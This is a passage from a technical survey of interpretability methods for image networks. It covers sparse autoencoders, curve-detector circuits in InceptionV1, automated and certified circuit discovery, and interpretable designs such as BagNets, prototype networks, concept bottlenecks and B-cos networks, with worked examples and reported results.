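If only red is present, the two units hold 1 and 0. The encoder calculates 2 − 1 = 1 for red, −2 for green, −2 for blue and 1 − 1 = 0 for the last feature. The ReLU leaves only red, with a strength of 1, so the autoencoder has found a feature that neither unit represents alone. The decoder then returns exactly 1 and 0.

If red and green are both present, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87. The first three features come out at zero or below, and "red+green" at 1. The rebuilt activations are again exact. An autoencoder could also rebuild them with red and green each at 1, but the penalty would be 2λ instead of λ. If red and green occur together often enough, training will favour the combined feature, even if the rest of the network treats the two colours separately.

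So a low loss doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the network's own features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list known faults besides such merging. One concept can split across several features, or a general feature can fail to respond to cases that a more specialised feature covers instead.

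### Changing a feature and watching the output

The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that a person can test a description by changing the feature. Stevens and colleagues encode a picture's activations, alter one strength, decode the result and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. The rest of the network then runs on the edited activations. Because the decoder is a weighted sum, the whole procedure comes down to moving x along one direction d(k):

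x′ = x + (new strength − old strength) · d(k)

Researchers selected the wing of a blue jay in a photograph and found the features most active there. The images that most strongly activated one of these features suggested that it responded to "blue feathers". When they reduced this feature, the network's predicted species changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a second network, which labels every part of a scene, they suppressed a feature that seemed to represent sand. The network then labelled the beach as "earth, ground" and "water", while its labels elsewhere hardly changed.

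A heat map could have highlighted the wing but not separated its colour from its shape. The description "blue feathers" also predicted which way the answer would move before anyone ran the test, and top-activating images alone can't provide this kind of evidence.

Stevens and colleagues also used features to compare networks. CLIP, which learns from captions, had a feature that responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. Another responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to the Argentinian flag. In DINOv2, which learns from images alone, the closest matches to these features were unreliable, and the best candidate for "Brazil" responded most to lamps.

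These cases are hand-picked, and Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that finding features to manipulate still takes manual exploration. Gu and colleagues took a more systematic approach, changing a feature inside a vision transformer and using another network to turn the edited activations back into a picture that shows what the feature adds. The images that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, but the birds were also in flight and their tails were prominent. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which suggests that it responds to colour rather than pose.

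To measure how much this helps, they gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, various kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar photographs activated it more. The test covered 1,000 features per setting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Random guessing would get 50% right.

| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
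|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The edited pictures improved the score in seven of eight settings, but always by less than two points. Showing photographs that did not activate the feature helped more. Written descriptions, which are what most people have in mind when they ask for an explanation, were the weakest evidence. They scored between 59% and 63% on birds and cars. However, the pairs were deliberately hard, and the descriptions were based only on the images that activated the feature most, so better descriptions may be possible.

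The edits were also less precise than in the blue jay example. When Gu and colleagues raised or lowered a feature of single patches, it moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. Features of the whole image, which they controlled through many patch features at once, did so in 87.0% of cases. They attribute the failures to limitations of both the autoencoder and the network that generates the images.

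### Six vision transformers compared

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to test again whether better networks are easier to understand. They compared six vision transformers, two trained on labelled images and four "foundation models" trained on larger collections without labels. For each network, they took 559 images and picked the three features that mattered most in classifying each image. After quality checks, they had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

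In one task, people studied a feature's top images, with heat maps showing where it was active, and a synthetic visualisation. They then clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. The score, called localizability, depends on the heat map's value at that spot. Some features are active almost everywhere and others in one corner, so Colin and colleagues rescaled the scores to make them comparable. If p is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m is the same share for the map's average value, then a click above the average scores

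s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m)

For a concentrated feature, m might be 0.8. A click at p = 0.9, where 90% of the pixels have lower values, then scores only 0.75. A click on a spot of average value always scores 0.5.

In the other task, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

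| Network | Learned from | Localizability (%) | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest localizability and agreement, so confidence is evidently not a reliable measure of understanding.

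Localizability had no significant correlation with accuracy on ImageNet, with skill at labelling the parts of a scene, or with the ability to group patches into objects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work by Bau and colleagues, had suggested that interpretability was related to how useful a network's features are for other tasks. But the localizability comparison covered only six networks, so only an extremely strong correlation would have been significant. The rank correlations with the first two measures were negative, at −0.48 and −0.54, so a trade-off between performance and interpretability is still possible. The results do count against the hope that better networks will automatically be easier to describe, which agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues.

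Localizability did go with how concentrated a feature's activity was, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That makes sense, because a feature active in one small area gives people something definite to look at, and one spread over half the picture doesn't. DINOv3's training encourages local features, and it scored well above DINOv2. (The scores rely on heat maps, with all their problems, but a different heat-map method gave broadly the same order.)

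Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but make little sense to people. The experiment can't distinguish this from the autoencoders simply working less well on those networks.

### Testing the autoencoders themselves

The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality don't show whether it has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in practice, each design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

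They then trained autoencoders on language models, with some of the autoencoders' weights frozen at random values or held close to them. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. An autoencoder can evidently get most of its score on the standard tests without learning the right directions. The finding directly parallels the heat maps that looked the same for trained and random networks, although these results come from text.

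For vision, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares several quality measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision transformer and image collection. One measure is a new automatic test in which a captioning model describes each cell of a 4×4 grid over a picture. A language model takes the captions and the feature's activations, proposes a concept, and uses it to predict the activations on other pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

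The autoencoders reconstructed at least 89% of the variation in the activations, but their average scores on this test ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. This score and a rival measure of whether a feature has a single meaning did not correlate strongly with each other or with anything else. One of the few strong correlations was that sparser autoencoders had directions that overlapped more. This contradicts the theory behind sparse autoencoders, in which few active features and nearly perpendicular directions should go together.

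These results call for caution because the 27 combinations involve only three autoencoder designs, one of which had half its features active at once and so was hardly sparse. The captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may be due to the captioner. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model's scores with people's on 14 pictures and found a correlation of 0.62, but with so few pictures the true figure could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Still, using a different one of these measures would often lead to a different choice of autoencoder.

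Klotz and colleagues used concepts that people had already labelled, as Bau and colleagues had done for units. Their collections included bird photographs with notes on details such as a striped belly. For each concept they looked for the feature, or combination of up to three features, that was active on the same pictures:

F1 = 2 × (pictures with both) / (pictures with the feature + pictures with the concept)

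If a feature is active on 50 pictures, the concept applies to 100 and 30 are in both sets, F1 is 60/150 = 0.4. Such a match could still be a coincidence, perhaps because the feature responds to branches and striped birds tend to sit on them. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. The features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The score is the average change in the "striped" features minus the average change in the "plain" features. It is 2 for a perfect result and 0 if nothing responds.

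Both scores dropped clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations. Of three existing measures, one barely changed, one dropped only for the collection of everyday scenes, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder.

Trained autoencoders therefore find something that random ones lack, which partly answers Korznikov and colleagues. But larger autoencoders were not always better. With the TopK design on birds, matches with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features. The response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell steeply, so the extra features fitted the labels without responding to the details they seemed to represent.

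All the designs also did much worse than a linear probe, a weighted sum of the same activations trained on the labels for one concept. A weighted sum could detect from the activations whether the belly was striped, but the autoencoder had not isolated that information in a few features. A probe is therefore the better choice when the concept is already known. An autoencoder is more useful for finding features that nobody thought to label, but there are no annotations to check those features against. The remaining way to test a feature's description is to change the feature and see whether the output changes as the description predicts.

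## Tracing circuits through a vision network

Knowing what a unit responds to does not explain how the network computes the response. Explaining that requires tracing a circuit, the subset of units and connections that produces the response. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, suggested doing this for a whole network, even if it took thousands of hours. The most complete circuit tracing so far is of a family of ten units in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet.

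### Ten units that respond to curves

The ten units are in a layer called 3b, a few convolutions from the pixels. Each responds most to curves at one orientation, and less as the curve turns away from it. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) wanted to know whether curves themselves cause the response, whether many kinds of curve do, whether the units also respond to anything unrelated, and whether together they cover every orientation.

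Gradient ascent on these units always produced curves, even when the program had to make several distinct pictures. Such pictures can mislead, so the researchers also studied photographs across the whole range of activations. For unit 379, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle, and unrelated images. These categories separated cleanly by activation.

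Many of the images that activated unit 379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into the unit. Before the ReLU, the unit's activation is the sum of these products plus a constant, so each product is the exact contribution of one earlier activation. This method attributed the unit's response to the curves in the images. It also revealed faint curves in images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, because he had looked at so many that afterimages got in the way.

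The evidence is less clear for weak activations, which are far more common than strong ones. Cammarata and colleagues therefore measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average activation. An activation of 1,000 that occurs once in 1,000 cases contributes as much as an activation of 10 that occurs once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the average. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, but the 55% figure alone would not rule out a second function.

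Drawn curves allowed a more controlled test. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. Describing a unit as responding to curves at a particular angle therefore captures the general pattern well but misses some abrupt changes.

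### How the weights build a curve

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out how earlier layers produce these responses. Small edge filters combine into lines, and lines combine into curves. A curve unit has positive weights for lines that follow its curve and negative weights for lines that conflict with it. A toy version needs only three positions and three kinds of line:

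```
                 left   middle   right
rising line        1       0      -1
level line         0       1       0
falling line      -1       0       1
```

Suppose a line detector outputs 1 where its line is present and 0 elsewhere, and the curve unit has a bias of −1. An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. A level line scores 0. A dish, which falls and then rises, scores −1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU changes to 0. A pointed roof with no level part scores 1. The real units behave similarly. Straight lines tend to leave them near zero before the ReLU, opposing curves push them far below zero, and angles produce a partial response.

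Rotating the whole pattern of weights gives a detector for curves at another angle. InceptionV1 contains many such rotated copies, so anyone who understands one largely understands the others. This makes the circuit manageable, although it has about 50,000 weights.

The researchers then tested their understanding by writing a short program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, following the account above instead of copying the trained values. On drawn curves, the hand-written units approximated the trained ones across a range of sizes and orientations, but they handled colour and texture less well. According to Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, inserting the hand-written units into InceptionV1 mostly recovered its original performance. The problems on the list include how much of the performance such units can recover and how well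 they could work if they included colour.

This test is demanding because a vague idea of how a circuit works isn't enough to choose a value for each weight. Passing it doesn't prove that the trained circuit works in exactly the same way, since different weights can produce similar responses. Even so, few other explanations of a vision network have passed a test this strict.

The approach also works for features that people would not expect to find. *Curve Detectors* describes units that were easier to anticipate, since biologists had already found similar cells in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a family of fifteen units in layer 3a that nobody had predicted. They respond where there is fine detail on one side and a coarser pattern on the other.

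### What the account of single units missed

The ten curve units leave gaps, including two large ranges of angles to which none responds strongly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the missing detectors in directions spread over several units. Some of the features Gorton found matched the known units, and others responded to curves in the gaps.

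Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles. It contributed mainly to three features, two that each responded to curves at one of the angles and a third that responded to both. To see whether the third was a fault of the autoencoder, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. The double feature became weaker and the single ones became stronger, as one would expect if the unit stores two features in superposition.

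Gorton acknowledges that these examples are selected. The main autoencoder for this layer also covered only one of its parallel branches. When Gorton later trained another autoencoder on the whole layer, many features were spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the original branch had only about 80% of its weight there.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the separate curve detectors, whether units or directions, are fragments of one structure. Their version of the autoencoder switches on blocks of directions instead of single directions. One block was active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through an angle θ, the activations in this block trace a closed loop, which, apart from a constant, is a sum of waves:

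m(θ) = Σ [ a(n) · cos(nθ) + b(n) · sin(nθ) ]

Here a(n) and b(n) are fixed patterns of activity, and n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. The wave with n = 1 accounts for 59% of the variation and takes a different value for every orientation. The wave with n = 2 accounts for 18% and is the same for two curves 180 degrees apart. This may be why some curve units in earlier layers also respond to curves 180 degrees from their preferred angle. The wave with n = 3 accounts for 12% and repeats every 120 degrees.

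An autoencoder designed to find blocks will find some, but nothing forced a single block to cover every angle or to use its 16 available dimensions in such an orderly way. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also found curve detectors in vision transformers, using similar drawings, so they are not unique to InceptionV1.

Researchers have thus described the best-understood part of any vision network in three ways in six years: as ten units, as a larger set of directions, and as a continuous loop. The first description was a useful approximation, since the hand-written weights worked with it. But Cammarata's team would not have found the missing detectors by studying the ten units for longer, because no single unit corresponds to them.

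### Letting a program find the circuit

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. A program removes each connection in turn, or replaces the signal it carries, and measures how much the output changes. If the output hardly changes, the program discards the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit.

In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) used pruning to find the connections that preserve one unit's responses. For a unit that responds to concentric circles, they found separate sub-circuits for arcs at different angles, while arcs of different sizes at the same angle shared a sub-circuit.

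In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start from a single photograph. Their program picks units whose activation on that photograph is in the top 1% across all samples. It then silences each one and measures how far the activations in the next layer fall. If three units in that layer fall by 4, 1 and 0, their shares of the total fall are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The program links the silenced unit to a unit in the next layer if that unit's share is large and the two units have many of their most activating photographs in common. It then repeats this from the next layer.

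Kwon and colleagues applied this method to five networks, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In ResNet-50, it found 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard, including ones for sky, flags and a clock, and 11 for a photograph of a window screen. Requiring shared photographs makes the circuits easier to read, but it may remove links that affect the network's behaviour but make no sense to people. The method also traced a circuit for red and orange in a separate collection of bird photographs. This shows that the search works on other images, but not that a circuit found on one collection predicts the network's behaviour on another.

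### Circuits of connections in vision transformers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, search for connections instead of units. They first make a second version of each picture in which the object is missing. To do this, a program cuts out a zebra, for instance, and an image generator fills the hole with plausible background. Each component v of the network then receives

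input(v) = Σ [ i(u) · r(u, x) + (1 − i(u)) · r(u, x′) ]

The sum runs over the earlier components u that feed v. If the connection is in the circuit, i is 1 and the signal r comes from the original picture x. Otherwise, i is 0 and r comes from the altered picture x′.

Suppose three connections add up to the score for "zebra", and the program discards any connection whose replacement lowers the score by less than 0.6:

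| Connection | Signal with the zebra | Signal without it | Score after replacement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | Keep |
| B | 1 | 1 | 6 | Discard |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 | Discard |

The original score is 6, and the score with only A in the circuit is 5.5. B and C still supply 2.5 of those 5.5 points, because they carry signals from the altered picture. If B responds to grassland, the network may be using the background as evidence of a zebra, but B will never appear in the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it directs the search towards objects, but it is a serious drawback for someone looking for shortcuts.

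Researchers call a circuit faithful if the network performs a task almost as well when restricted to it. In ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the circuits kept near-perfect accuracy for their class with fewer than 10% of the network's connections. They had about a tenth as many connections as comparably accurate circuits from the best rival method. The method that found these smaller circuits also found very small ones in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

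This accuracy covers only pictures that belong to the circuit's own class, so a circuit that labelled everything "zebra" would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues found that combining the circuits for two classes could tell the classes apart without further training, which is evidence against that extreme case. They also found support in interventions. Suppressing circuits that responded to misleading written labels reduced the share of pictures the network misclassified because of large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell by about one percentage point. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

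A circuit found this way isn't unique. Suppose components A and B both detect zebras, and the next component takes the larger of their two signals. If the program tests A first, it discards A because B is enough, and then it has to keep B. If it tests B first, it discards B and keeps A. Both circuits are faithful, but each leaves out part of the mechanism.

Repeating the search with different pictures of the same class gave circuits whose connections overlapped with an IoU of 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. They leave to future work the question of how the circuits relate to performance on unfamiliar kinds of image.

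### Circuits with a stability guarantee

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address both stability and unfamiliar images. They repeat an existing search 1,000 times, and in each run, each example picture has a 0.6 probability of being deleted. A unit enters the final circuit only if more than 95% of the searches select it.

One extra picture can affect only the searches that include it, which are 40% of the total. A unit with more than 95% support therefore still has more than 55% after the change. For a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of changes the guarantee covers is

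r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or swapped picture, with 99.9% confidence. To cover five changes at the same threshold, each search would have to delete about 89% of the pictures, which is practical only with a large collection.

The theorem's formula guarantees only majority support for the unit, which is weaker than the stated guarantee that the unit stays in the circuit. A unit with 57% support after the change would fall below the 95% threshold, so a new search could leave it out as undecided.

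Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The circuits were derived from ordinary ImageNet pictures. For each circuit, they zeroed all units outside it and measured accuracy on pictures of its class. These pictures came from ImageNet and four collections of less familiar images: ImageNet-A (photographs that networks tend to get wrong), OOD-CV (objects in unusual conditions), ImageNet-C (distortions such as blur) and ImageNet-O (anomalous objects).

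| Images | Accuracy of whole network (%) | Ordinary circuit (%) | Certified circuit (%) | Units in certified circuit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 | 34 |
| ImageNet-A | 7 | 60 | 94 | 34 |
| OOD-CV | 20 | 73 | 93 | 27 |
| ImageNet-C | 57 | 72 | 92 | 42 |
| ImageNet-O | 81 | 93 | 98 | 42 |

The ordinary circuits were larger, with 40% or 70% of the units. The table gives the best result for each method and collection over all circuit sizes, which makes both methods look better. When the researchers searched again for circuits on the other collections, the certified ones generally overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than the ordinary ones did.

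However, the certified circuit is too accurate to be a faithful account of what ResNet-101 does with the ImageNet-A photographs. The whole network classifies 7% of them correctly and the circuit 94%, so the two must disagree on at least 87%. The circuit may still be a good crocodile detector, because removing units that support other classes makes it easier to get the one remaining class right.

The units that fail the stability test raise a similar problem. For digital watches, many of these units responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues treat hands and wrists as spurious cues, and removing the units raised the circuit's accuracy. But if the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation of the network should include them.

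### How much of a network has anyone explained?

The curve circuit contains about 50,000 of InceptionV1's roughly seven million weights, or less than 1%. Researchers have sorted the 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into groups, but some remain uncategorised, and naming a group explains much less than tracing a circuit. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, explored later layers. In one example, features for animals facing left and right feed a feature for animal faces, which feeds features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. Bozoukov uses such examples to illustrate a trend and doesn't attempt a full catalogue.

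Automated searches cover more of the route from pixels to label than the work on curves, but they mostly identify which parts matter without describing what each part computes. The work on curves describes the computation but ends well before the label. No network discussed here has an account that describes the computation all the way from pixels to label.

There is a good case that the main obstacle is labour. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. At three months for every ten units, analysing the first five layers alone would take 26 years. Yet they found a family's basic function easy to recognise, and rotated copies reduce the work. Nanda adds that very few people worked on vision circuits before most of the field turned to language models. On this view, more people and better software would eventually complete the analysis.

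But more labour alone would not have found Gorton's missing detectors, which required a different idea of what to look for. Units that respond to unrelated things had already blocked the original project in later layers. It can also be unclear which description of a unit is right. A unit in layer 4a looked like a detector for upward curves with puzzling responses at two other angles, until photographs suggested that it responded to the tops of cups and pans. Redundancy is another difficulty, because two different circuits for the same class can both be faithful.

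None of this shows that a complete explanation is impossible in principle. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, concludes that the methods need both conceptual and practical improvements, which fits the evidence from vision. In the early layers, the main problem is probably the amount of labour required. In the later ones, researchers still have to work out what the parts are and how to tell whether a circuit matches the network.

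One way to make progress on this question, from Nanda's list, is to write the weights for another circuit by hand, starting with other early units. Doing the same for a late circuit, such as the one for dogs' fur and legs, would be much stronger evidence that labour is the only obstacle.

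## Networks designed to be explained

Researchers use heat maps, visualisations and circuits to try to explain networks trained only for accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail or medical diagnosis, people should use models they can understand from the start instead of trying to explain a black box afterwards.

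Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could simply replace it. Any real explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user can't tell where. Explanations may also leave out what matters. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a husky. (A short explanation can omit detail without being false, so the first argument is weaker than the second.)

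Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, which is the usual argument for opaque ones. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

Rudin expects such cases to be common because, when data is limited, many different models usually score close to the best. A large, varied set of these models probably includes one that people can understand. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes uses wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

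This argument is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age. A single pixel means little, and Rudin accepts that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. The argument about many good models is a reason to look for an understandable image network, but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Researchers have tried at least four designs.

### BagNets: adding up small patches

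Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, altered ResNet-50 so that each position in its last layer depends on only a small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network turns each square into 2,048 numbers and takes a weighted sum of them for every class. The class score is the average over all the squares:

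score(k) = average over patches p of w(k) · h(p)

Here h(p) is the list of numbers for patch p, and w(k) holds the weights for class k. The user sees a heat map of the patch scores, which is exact because the network averages those scores. The arrangement of the patches has no effect, so five separate wheels would give more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

The maps showed that BagNets often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a green background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. A BagNet misclassified a cleaver as a "Granny Smith" apple because of the green edges of sliced cucumber. The maps also predicted which image regions influenced ordinary networks, and did so better than several heat-map methods that had full access to those networks.

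However, the map doesn't explain why a patch got its score. A deep network still turns the 3,267 numbers in a 33×33 colour patch into evidence for "tench". A person has to guess what the high-scoring patches have in common, which is easy when they show fingers but may be harder when they show only a bit of texture.

Even the simple part is hard to read by eye. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people BagNet maps for four bird species and asked which species the network had predicted, which is always the one whose map has the most evidence. People were right 50.4% of the time when the network's prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

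### Prototype networks: "this looks like that"

A prototype network justifies its answer by pointing to similar parts of training pictures. In the version by Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, called ProtoPNet, convolutional layers turn a photograph of a bird into a 7×7 grid, with a list of numbers z in each cell. The network also stores ten prototypes p for each of 200 species, and compares every prototype with every cell:

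similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ), where d is the distance between z and p

If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, and a cell with d² = 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps each prototype's highest score and takes a weighted sum of these scores for each species.

Training pulls each picture towards a prototype of its own species and pushes it away from prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of that species, so that it can show the prototype to the user. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the program matched the bird's head to a stored head with a score of 6.5 and its wing to a stored wing with a score of 4.4.

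These matches are part of the computation, but two image parts count as similar when the network's internal numbers for them are close, whether or not they look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, changed pixels by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received, and still identified the species correctly.

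In a second experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. The similarity scores for test photographs of those species dropped sharply when the compression was absent, although people could barely see a difference. The network was evidently using traces of compression, while its display showed matching heads and wings. Such a display could also fail to show that a network relies on scanner noise, already a suspected shortcut in chest X-rays.

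The location of a match can mislead too. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that each cell of the grid can draw on the whole picture, so the evidence for a match shown as a box around the head may have come from elsewhere. Their network limits how much of the picture each cell can use.

People also judge similarity differently from these networks. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, Kim, Meister and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between people's similarity ratings and the network's. People found 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong answers convincing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked for fine-grained ratings of a vague quality and hid the scores that the network uses. These choices may explain part of the low correlation, but they don't affect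 the results of Hoffmann and colleagues, who used no ratings.

Later versions address several of these faults. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, adversarial training and more varied training pictures made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, found that prototypes often repeat one another, so they formed prototypes by grouping features from large pretrained networks. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that shows several training patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to see what the patches have in common.

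### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models explain their predictions with words instead of example patches. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one network to score named concepts, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", and a second, smaller one to predict the label from those scores alone. Users can see and correct the scores. If a radiologist changes "bone spur" to "absent", the model recalculates how severe the arthritis is.

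The two parts can be trained separately, with the second learning from the true concepts, or in sequence, with the second learning from the first part's scores. They can also be trained jointly, with a loss that adds the label error to the concept error.

The scores can carry information that their names do not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose crows and ravens both have black wings, but the network scores "black wing" at 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens. The second part can then use this difference to tell the species apart. If a person looking at a raven corrects the score from 0.85 to 1, the prediction may change to "crow".

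In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on the standard collection of bird photographs. Classifiers given only human annotations of 112 concepts in each photograph identified at most 37.5% of the birds, while concept models usually score above 70%. The gap is large, although 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit because the annotations are noisy and allow only yes or no.

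Much of the extra information came from outside the part that the concept refers to. A simple classifier could recover the species from a ResNet-50's concept scores 72% of the time, but only 43% of the time from the scores of a BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches.

Using small patches didn't ensure that the network detected each concept in the right place. The usual training labels give every bird of a species the same concepts, even if its tail isn't visible. A network can therefore recognise the species from the head and infer the tail's features. With these labels, the BagNet's strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With labels made for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

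Some recent models have a more basic fault, which is that their concepts may make no difference. These models compute concept scores as a weighted sum of image features, and class scores as a weighted sum of the concept scores, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum of the image features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings of letters as the "concepts", and also with terms from Roman law. They recommend adding a ReLU step to the part that computes the concepts, so that the choice of concepts affects the accuracy.

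According to Saralajew and colleagues, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that a model may need some leakage when its list of concepts is incomplete. This is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but the user then needs to know how much of the answer the named concepts account for.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a stricter design in which each internal number must predict its concept, as in ordinary training, and the concept must also predict the number. This leaves less room for the number to carry other information.

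Another check is to shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures and retrain. If the predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance. On sets of small photographs, the design in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. But a low leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the ECBM design showed almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

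### B-cos networks: one weighted sum per picture

The other three designs make the last steps readable and leave a deep network in front of them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed every layer instead. An ordinary unit's weighted sum equals |w| · |x| · cos θ, where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the lists of weights and inputs, and θ is the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

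output = |x| · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

With B = 2, an input that points in exactly the same direction as the weights gives the full output |x|, while one with a cosine of 0.5 gives a quarter of |x|. The weights therefore have to resemble patterns in the pictures to produce high scores.

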